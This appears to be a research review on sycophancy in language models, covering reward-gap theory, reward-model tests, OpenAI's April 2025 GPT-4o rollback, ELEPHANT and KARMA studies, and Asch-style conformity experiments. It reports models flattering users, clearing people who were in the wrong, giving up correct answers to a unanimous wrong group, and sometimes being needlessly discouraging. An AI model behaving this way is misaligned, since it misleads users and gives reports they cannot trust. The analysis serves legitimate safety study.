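Here p is the share of answers that agree before tuning. The average weight is m₁ for agreeing answers, m₀ for correcting answers, and m for all answers.

Suppose 20% of answers initially agree with the user, every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.5, every correcting answer has a reward of 0, and β is 2. Then m₁ is e^1, or 2.72, and m₀ is 1. The average weight m is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, so agreement rises from 20% to about 40%. If the agreeing answers instead have a reward of −0.5, agreement falls to about 8%. The same optimisation pressure can therefore double sycophancy or more than halve it, depending on which kind of answer has the higher reward.

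The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same answer, so tuning changes such a model very little. The table shows how often the model agrees after tuning, for three starting points.

| Agreement before tuning | Gap +0.5, β = 2 | Gap −0.5, β = 2 | Gap +0.5, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 99% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 60% |

Moderate tuning should therefore increase sycophancy most on questions where the model is least confident, which may also be where users have the most trouble spotting errors. Strong tuning can make even a confident model sycophantic. With β at 10, the model that initially agreed with the user 1% of the time agrees more than half the time.

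Real answers of the same kind vary in reward, but when optimisation is weak, only the average for each kind matters. Agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap and trace it to the raters. The gap depends only on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over all such pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

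The statistic averages log-odds, which give lopsided losses extra weight, so it can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is such crude flattery that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

Very weak optimisation would reduce agreement in this case, as the negative gap predicts. But with β at 2, tuning would raise a model's agreement rate from 20% to 34%. It nearly eliminates the crude flattery and makes the more skilful agreement more common. The mean reward gap therefore reliably predicts the change in agreement only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few excellent corrections could also reduce agreement even if the mean gap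 were positive.

The statistic also differs from political bias. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, it can be positive both for a user who supports helmet laws and for one who opposes them. Collecting opinions from equal numbers of supporters and opponents would not remove this preference.

### Agreement and correction in public reward models

These results assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and they don't show how often real reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted. The user either tentatively suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human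 choices.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The three reward models gave similar results, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the other 60% to 70%, answers that corrected the user scored higher on average, so these reward models discouraged sycophancy more often than they encouraged it.

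The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The net effect depends on both the size of the score gaps and the number of prompts on each side. In the one pair of models they compared, the version tuned with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its starting version.

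The figure of 30% to 40% may be too high or too low. The researchers told the model to support the user when writing one set of answers and to put accuracy first when writing the other. The agreeing answers may therefore have been warmer or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. In some of the prompts, the user may not be mistaken. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the paper's templates the user suggests the correct answer. If the total includes such prompts, the agreeing answer was the right one to prefer on some of them. Developers' own reward models are often much larger and may recognise false claims more reliably.

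### Who does the rating

Raters could favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the answer they think is true. For example, a rater who also thinks that muscle turns into fat will pick the agreeing answer without any wish to please the user.

The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then always shares the user's misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling. They conjecture that it makes reward models and language models more sycophantic than labelling by independent raters does, but they did not test this. To test it directly, researchers could ask people to write prompts that reveal what they believe, have both the writers and strangers rate the same answers, and train a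 reward model on each set of ratings.

The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own questions. A person who describes a quarrel with their sister has a stake in the answer that a stranger doesn't. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other two datasets in its users, its topics and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship. Using independent raters also wouldn't solve the problem when a misconception is common, because many raters would share it.

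If the bias comes from people, another option is to replace them with explicit rules or an AI judge. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports such methods, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can introduce the same bias in a different way. They had a version of Claude write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide rewarded answers for validating users' views and penalised them for challenging those views.

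For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small language model with a guide that emphasised the value and another with a guide that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first copy agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the second. Supportiveness showed the largest difference, about 6 points. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows how well-meant instructions to a judge can reward agreement, but it does not measure how often this happens.

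### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most widely discussed case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

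In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

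Thumbs-up data is the closest equivalent to Reddit karma in AI training, because ordinary users supply it with one click and give no reason. But any reader can vote on a Reddit comment, while a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, which makes it the purest form of author-coupled labelling. If a forum worked this way, only the person who asked a question could vote on the replies, so members hoping for upvotes would have to please the asker instead of the group.

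OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. A model that has learned to earn approval by agreeing too much will tend to look better in a trial that measures approval.

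The episode is good evidence that a developer can make a model noticeably more sycophantic by changing its rewards, and that many users approve at first. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes the thumbs-up signal and keeps the other changes.

### Siding with the poster against the crowd

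On factual questions, researchers can recognise sycophancy by comparing the answer with the truth. Requests for personal advice have no such standard, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses other people's judgments. It defines social sycophancy as doing too much to protect the user's "face", a sociological term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect face by affirming the user, or by avoiding criticism and blunt advice.

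Part of their material came from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where commenters judge who was at fault in a personal conflict. In one post, the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human comment blamed the poster, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and praised their intention to clean up.

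An earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reported that eight models sided with the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly. The rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

The verdicts are an imperfect standard because each one comes from the top-voted comment, and early votes can influence which comment reaches the top. A model's disagreement with a verdict may also reflect different moral standards rather than a tendency to please the user.

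The published version of the study tries to rule out the possibility that the models only apply different moral standards from the forum's. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, and asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts, although under a consistent moral standard one of them should usually be at fault.

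This result could still reflect general leniency. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random, regardless of their stories, would clear both sides 49% of the time. The rewritten stories may also have left out damaging details, in which case clearing the second narrator would be reasonable. Researchers could separate leniency from siding with the user by presenting the same conflict as one between two strangers and checking whether the verdicts become harsher. Either way, users who were in the wrong are often told they did nothing wrong.

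The published version also compared the style of the answers. On general requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60%. On posts where the forum blamed the poster, the models were on average 46 percentage points more protective of the poster than the human commenters were. A protective answer can still find the poster at fault, for example by calling their frustration understandable but saying they were wrong. The human comments on those posts are also unusually blunt, since they are the top-voted ones from a forum for judging strangers.

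These comparisons also do not show that preference training is responsible, because they measure finished models against people rather than against the same models before tuning. The researchers did find that preference datasets reward socially sycophantic answers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such answers affect people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. The abstract reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is probably in percentage points, because The Decoder reported that people affirmed the actions 39% of the time and that the models' rates were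 38 to 55 points higher.

### Sycophancy rates in 2026

Models now differ too much in sycophancy for a single rate to describe them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement, for example by having the user appeal to authority, flatter the model or express distress. Depending on the model, between 0.18% and 47.88% of answers agreed with the user when they should have challenged them. An AI judge scored the answers, and in two checks it matched people's judgments on about 92% and 93% of items. Because the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, these rates do not show how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

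Models were more likely to agree with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. On average, they agreed with these users 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed most open to disagreement.

Information about the user also increased agreement. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse. The profiles described invented people, and real ones may be patchier and have less effect.

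Reasoning before answering may reduce sycophancy. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) applied the two-sided r/AmItheAsshole test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and found that it sided with both narrators less often than the other models did. This result does not show that the reasoning was the cause, because DeepSeek R1 is only one model and also differs from the others in its training.

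Developers now report on sycophancy when they release models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. A test that counts only undue agreement would not detect this increase, and would give a perfect score to a model that contradicted every user. Tests of sycophancy therefore also need cases in which the user is right, to check that the model still agrees.

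## Language models trained on Reddit votes

Training a model on forum votes shows the effects of forum approval more directly than studying thumbs-up buttons or paid raters, which are only analogous to karma. Developers have trained models on these votes in various forms since 2019. They first used votes to choose text worth imitating, and later to teach models which of two replies people prefer. Nearly all of these projects were meant to improve answers and did not test whether the models became more agreeable, but a 2026 experiment called KARMA did.

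### Links with a score of three

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an early language model trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality text, OpenAI built the dataset, called WebText, only from pages that Reddit members had linked to in posts with at least "3 karma", meaning the post's score rather than a member's running total. The company treated this score as a rough sign that other people had found the link interesting, whether educational or funny. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* adds that WebText covered posts up to December 2017 and left out duplicates and Wikipedia.

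This is a very weak form of training on approval. A post starts with a score of 1, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach 3, and a page qualified if any one post linking to it did so. An essay against helmet laws could qualify through a small forum for opponents of those laws, even if every cycling forum had voted it down. Scores above 3 made no difference to the dataset, so herding that lifted a post from 50 to 500 had no effect. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate the pages, without the votes.

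### Turning votes into comparisons

Forums are an easy source of comparisons for training a reward model, since any two replies to the same post can be compared if their scores differ. But scores also depend on when a reply was posted and how visible it was, and researchers have dealt with this in different ways.

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on about 41 million pairs of Reddit replies. The researchers paired two replies only if they answered the same comment, appeared within an hour of each other and had scores that differed by at least a set amount. Among possible replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language), the model gave "Me too!" the lowest predicted score and a reply that pointed to a textbook the highest. This is only one example,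 but it suggests that bare agreement isn't what earns upvotes.

Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used forum votes in the first stage of training preference models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they trained the models on millions of pairs of texts from public sites, then on a much smaller number of judgments chosen for the task. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs and Reddit 1.1 million. Each Reddit pair came from a single post in one of about 50 subreddits that the researchers trusted, such as r/askscience and r/changemyview. They describe no correction for timing, so an early comment could score higher just because more people saw it. On Stack Exchange, they rounded upvotes on a logarithmic scale to reduce the effect of popularity, so answers with 100 and 120 upvotes counted as equal and were not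 paired.

The warm-up helped, especially for larger models, but the forum's exact rankings transferred poorly. With 500 pairs of task-specific data, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher when the warm-up taught the model only to label comments good or bad than when it taught the model to rank them. Askell and colleagues suspect that a forum's ranking often differs from the one a developer wants, so the model has to unlearn it.

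The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from 18 subreddits, has a stricter rule on timing. In each of its 385,000 pairs, the preferred comment is the later one, so its higher score can't be the result of being posted earlier. (One line of the documentation states the reverse, but the rest of the page and the data fields match the rule given here.) The dataset draws on at most 50 comments per post to keep a few busy threads from dominating. *VPO* (2024), which used the vote counts directly in preference training, took at most five pairs per post. The dataset is still used as a benchmark of community preferences, for example in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026).

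The timing rule doesn't remove herding, because a late comment can also get a lucky early upvote. Stanford warns of this in its documentation and adds that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. The rule that matters more for dissent is that both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2, so comments that readers voted down don't appear even as the losing half. A reward model trained on this data learns to tell liked comments from better-liked ones, and gets little evidence about what a community rejects. About 11% of the pairs come from the debate forum r/changemyview, where the winning reply probably disagrees with the person it answers, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy.

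### Which forum's votes are useful

Votes from Reddit seem to be worse training data than votes from Stack Exchange. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same model, each on 800,000 pairs from one of the sites, and tested how well they could pick the better of two answers. The Stack Exchange copy scored higher on all five benchmarks. On the benchmark that uses ordinary people's choices between chatbot answers, the Reddit copy picked the answer people preferred 55.1% of the time, not much better than chance, and the Stack Exchange copy did so 62.8% of the time.

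The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and added the result to Alibaba's internal RLHF process. Forum votes have therefore been used in commercial training, though in this case they came from sites where users mostly vote on answers about programming and mathematics. The labels also depend on whether the person who asked the question accepted the answer. Alibaba counted acceptance as one more upvote, while Anthropic added one point to the answer's logarithmic score, which is about the same as doubling its upvotes.

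Even votes on technical questions are an unreliable guide to accuracy. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored AI-written answers based on relevant evidence lower than irrelevant answers taken from related questions. The model may have learned the style of forum answers better than it learned to recognize correct ones.

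Reddit votes may be more useful for teaching tone. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) tuned a small model on votes from r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis get support from other members. Raters gave its replies an average of 4.36 for empathy, against 2.93 for the community's own comments. But GPT-5-nano, which the researchers had not tuned on these votes, got 4.27, so the votes may not explain the high score. The raters also judged readability, connection, safety and how practical the advice was, but not whether a reply endorsed a false belief.

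### How the KARMA experiment worked

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, wanted models that could "read the room", meaning that they would joke or reply sympathetically when appropriate. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 Reddit communities. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered, so a reply to a comment with a score of 50 needed at least 20.

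The percentage is meant to make large and small communities comparable, but it sets a low bar for replies to unpopular comments. If the parent comment has a score of 2, the threshold is 0.8, and a reply that nobody voted on passes with its starting score of 1. Taken literally, the rule would also accept a reply with a score of −4 to a comment at −12. The label therefore partly measures how low the parent scored. Scott and Roberts don't mention correcting for how early a reply appeared.

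The reward model, a 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, used the post, the parent comment and some competing replies to estimate the probability that a comment was rewarding. It was right for 70.8% of comments it had not seen in this training. It would score a random rewarding comment higher than a random unrewarding one about 75% of the time. Some of this success could come from memory. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that popular items appear more often on the web, so a model may recognise them from its original training text instead of evaluating their content.

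Scott and Roberts then used the reward model to tune six language models, each in two ways. In one version, the models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and in the other they answered Reddit conversations. The models saw no Reddit text during the UltraChat tuning, so Reddit could affect them only through the reward. The optimisation pressure was moderate. If the paper's penalty setting of 0.5 has its usual meaning, β was 2. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, tuning under the ideal formula could then change the odds of one answer over another by a factor of at most 7.4.

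The table gives the results for sycophancy, where lower is better, and truthfulness, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Model | Sycophancy before | After chat | After Reddit | Truthfulness before | After chat | After Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.182 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.210 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.998 | 1.011 | 1.103 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
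| Pythia-70M | 0.001 | −0.011 | 0.003 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.002 | −0.012 | 0.003 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.003 | −0.010 | 0.002 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

### Karma did not reliably teach flattery

With chat data, sycophancy fell in five of the six models. Scott and Roberts describe the increase in the sixth, LLaMA-8B, as large, but it was only from 0.998 to 1.011. The overall fall was not statistically significant, and it hardly could have been with six models. The paper's threshold is a p-value of 0.01, and a signed-rank test (a standard test for before-and-after comparisons) gives 0.03 even when all six models move the same way.

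Sycophancy did not change in a consistent direction with Reddit data. It more than halved in the two Falcon models, rose by about a tenth in LLaMA-8B and barely changed in the Pythia models. Scott and Roberts had expected harmful side effects to be worse with Reddit text, partly because online communities can be echo chambers, but the opposite happened in the Falcon models.

The Pythia results are weak evidence either way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, these models scored between 20% and 25%, which is no better than guessing. Their sycophancy scores also started near zero, so there was no sycophancy to reduce. Only three other models could show much of an effect, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. The LLaMA-8B result is also doubtful, because the reward model belongs to the same family. Scott and Roberts suspect that this made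 it easier for LLaMA-8B to earn high rewards without the intended improvement.

The paper also does not give the units of the sycophancy score. The score can fall below 0 and exceed 1, so it isn't the share of answers that agree with the user. Scott and Roberts compared the tuned models only with untuned ones. Without models tuned on an unrelated reward, readers can't tell how much of any change came from karma rather than from tuning in general.

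A second version of the reward model also received the name of the community and the time of posting. It predicted votes better, with accuracy and related measures rising by 3% to 4%. But tuning with it raised Falcon-1B's sycophancy from 0.482 to 0.593, whereas tuning with the first version had lowered it to 0.383. Pythia-1B's sycophancy went from −0.002 to −0.015. Scott and Roberts think the second version relied on shortcuts unrelated to the quality of a reply, such as which communities vote generously. This is plausible, but only one model became more sycophantic, and such shortcuts don't explain why sycophancy in particular would increase.

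Information about the community can be useful. *ComPO* (2024) tuned models on Reddit preferences and told them which community they were writing for. People and AI judges preferred the resulting answers. Because the method is designed to fit each answer to its audience, it may well make a model conform more to each community, even if the model never flatters an individual user.

### Truthfulness fell, with an exception

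The clearest harm was to truthfulness. With chat data, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Since these models had seen no Reddit text during tuning, Scott and Roberts concluded that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy. General forgetting is unlikely to explain the drop, because scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by a percentage point or less with chat data.

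The paper's abstract goes further, stating that factuality fell in every condition. This is true of MMLU, where the declines were small, but not of TruthfulQA, where the paper's table shows that all three Pythia models improved after tuning on Reddit text, two of them by large margins.

The improvement probably doesn't mean that those models became more truthful. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B ended up with nearly identical scores (−5.435 and −5.436), although the second is about 14 times the size of the first. Their sycophancy and stereotyping scores also matched to three decimal places. Both models may have collapsed into producing much the same text whatever the question, or the table may contain an error.

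The units are a problem here too. Scores such as −23 look like logarithms of the probability that a model gives to a reference answer, although the paper doesn't say so. If so, a lower score means the model became less likely to give the correct answer in the reference answer's exact words, but doesn't show that it became more likely to state the misconception. Learning to write in a livelier style could also lower the score, because the true answer to a trick question is often dull.

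### Pleasing the audience instead of the user

If the drop in truthfulness is real, sycophancy may not have risen with it because the people who vote on a reply are mostly bystanders. Suppose someone correctly posts that goldfish can remember things for months. A reply joking that the goldfish has already forgotten this conversation might get far more upvotes than one that confirms the fact. The joke repeats a misconception and contradicts the person it answers. A reward model trained on such votes would favour popular errors without favouring agreement with the user.

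Research on upvotes fits this explanation. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues found that humour and relatability were the most widely rewarded traits across 80 subreddits, and a familiar misconception can easily be both funny and relatable. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy only in terms of the user's view, so a test for it can miss a model that has learned to side with the crowd.

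Votes could push a model towards a community's majority opinion in the same way, but KARMA does not measure this. The questions in TruthfulQA have correct answers, which many disputes between a forum's majority and its dissenters lack. Scott and Roberts also list political bias among the things they did not evaluate. Researchers could test for the effect by asking a model about subjects known to divide a community, and counting how often it takes each side before and after tuning on that community's votes.

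## Language models facing a unanimous majority

Tuning on karma exposes a model to a crowd's preferences during training. A model can also encounter a crowd's opinions in the text it is answering, such as a pasted forum thread or messages from other AI systems working on the same task. To test whether models conform to these opinions, researchers have adapted Asch's line experiment. They give the model a question along with the same wrong answer from several other "participants", and the model answers last. They compare its answer with the one it gives without the other replies.

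On a factual question, most raters would presumably prefer the correct answer, so a model that abandons it and agrees with the majority instead is probably moving away from its raters' consensus. Yielding in this test therefore does not show that the model has absorbed that consensus, and it is not sycophancy either.

### Six frontier models and a missing word

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) used ten sentences, each with a missing word, instead of Asch's lines, because judging the length of lines is an odd task for a program trained on text. In one sentence, Anna has studied for weeks but still has a feeling of "____" when she sees the trigonometry problems in her exam. The researchers tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and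 Gemini 4 Argon from Google.

Each model first filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then answered multiple-choice versions 100 times alone and 100 times each with 1, 2, 5 and 10 other participants. The other participants all chose whichever of two words the model had picked less often when alone. Most earlier studies asked many questions once each and counted the answers that flipped, whereas repeating one question shows how far the model's probabilities move.

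On its own, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" for Anna. When one participant had answered "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" in 22% of trials. This rate rose to 66% with two participants and 96% with five, then fell to 68% with ten. When the participants answered "excitement", GPT-6 Sol never gave that answer, however many participants there were.

When ten participants all gave the same word, the share of the model's answers that matched it rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model often wrote that word itself. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, 24 points for a word with a partly similar meaning, and 0 for a word with a very different meaning. All six models shifted towards words they already used, by between 33 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 73 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Increasing the group from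 five participants to ten made little difference on average. Models occasionally moved away from the group. One chose "deserted" over "empty" in 43% of trials when answering alone, but in only 2% after five or ten participants had chosen "deserted".

Asch's participants contradicted what they could plainly see. The nearest equivalent here is accepting a word that changes the meaning of the sentence, which the models almost never did. They mostly switched between words that both fitted, so they could follow the majority without choosing a wrong word. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare shifts towards words a model had already used with informational influence, and shifts towards words it had not used with normative influence, but they say these are only labels. A model could also adopt a synonym it had not used because it was a good suggestion.

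### How often models abandon a correct answer

Yielding does more harm when a question has one right answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts, with no answer options). The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models changed to the participants' wrong one.

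| Replies in the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong participant | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong participants | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, sounding certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping, so Hussain and Nielbo also analysed separately the answers that models had kept when one participant disagreed. When four participants disagreed, the models still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

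### Taking other answers as evidence

A model may conform to the majority for at least three reasons. It may treat the other answers as evidence. It may continue a pattern, because it was originally trained to predict text, and after four participants have said "B" the most likely next answer is "B". Or preference training may have taught it a general habit of agreeing, which carries over from users to other speakers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) calls something like this habit a plausible mechanism but does not test it. More than one of these causes may contribute to the same answer.

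Deferring to others can be entirely reasonable. Suppose a question has two options, and the model and four other participants each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another. If all four disagree with the model, the odds that the model is right are:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.08

That gives the model's own answer a probability of about 7% of being correct, so the model should switch. If the four are copies of one system that always make the same mistake, they count as a single opinion and the probability is 50%. In the experiments, the researchers had the participants give wrong answers, but that information isn't available to the model.

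If models weigh a group's answers as evidence, they should yield more when they can't check the answer themselves. Hussain and Nielbo found this pattern across the 57 subjects in MMLU, where yielding fell steeply as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.92). On MMLU, models changed 59.6% of their wrong answers when a unanimous group was correct, compared with 22.8% of their right answers when the group was wrong. Prompts that told models to stand firm made them resist correct groups as well as wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped models both accept correction and resist error only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could work out the answer.

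*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion with four smaller models and six simulated peers. A unanimous wrong group raised the share of correct answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%. A unanimous correct group raised the share of wrong answers that became right only from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the comparison group already leaned towards the correct answer, since three of its six peers gave it and the others each gave a different wrong one. A unanimous correct group therefore added three supporters of the right answer, while a unanimous wrong group removed three and had all six peers give the same wrong answer. The questions that models had got wrong were probably also harder.

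Changing the participants' stated reliability is a more direct test. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), seven participants gave 12 open models the same wrong answer, and the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the participants as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. Safety alignment is only loosely related to knowing the answer to a science question, so stating the participants' past accuracy would be a better test.

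The model also conformed more to its own group. When the researchers assigned it to Group Blue, it adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the participants were also in Group Blue, but only 4.2% of the time if they were in Group Green. The colours had no meaning, so evidence can't easily explain the difference. People show a much larger effect of this kind. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it did not. The models may have learned this behaviour from human writing, or may have treated the groups as relevant because the prompt mentioned them.

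*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested models on cases in which their own information and the group's were equally strong and pointed in opposite directions, so a model that only weighed the evidence would have favoured neither. The models favoured their own information in a low-uncertainty investment task but the group's in a high-uncertainty legal task. Uncertainty seems to make models defer to the group more than the evidence justifies, at least in the legal task.

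### Repetition in the text

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, checked whether the dialogue format alone could mislead a model. They replaced the unanimous wrong answers with wrong answers picked at random, so there was no majority to follow. Adding participants then barely changed the accuracy of the Llama 3 model they tested, whereas unanimous wrong answers reduced it considerably.

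They also replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen B, which substantially reduced conformity. The sentence gives the model the same evidence with less repetition, so repetition itself seems to increase conformity.

Simple copying can't be the whole explanation, however, because ten participants who answered "excitement" had no effect on GPT-6 Sol. Research on single users also suggests that more than copying is involved. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) located a small set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model produces its answer. These components were separate from those that copy repeated text, and they worked even when the user described the answer without using any of its words. It is unknown whether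 the same components respond to a majority.

Models may change some answers for reasons that have little to do with their peers' views. When all six simulated peers in Qu and colleagues' study said they were unsure, models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Being asked again may be enough to make a model change its answer, so studies that ask twice need a comparison in which the peers give no opinion.

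### Base and tuned models

Zhu and colleagues compared the tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. The tuned version conformed less in all four pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if training on approval taught models to follow a majority. The reduction was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but small for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. Tuning also reduced how often Llama 3 accepted a single user's wrong answer to a trivia question, from 63.2% to 25.2%.

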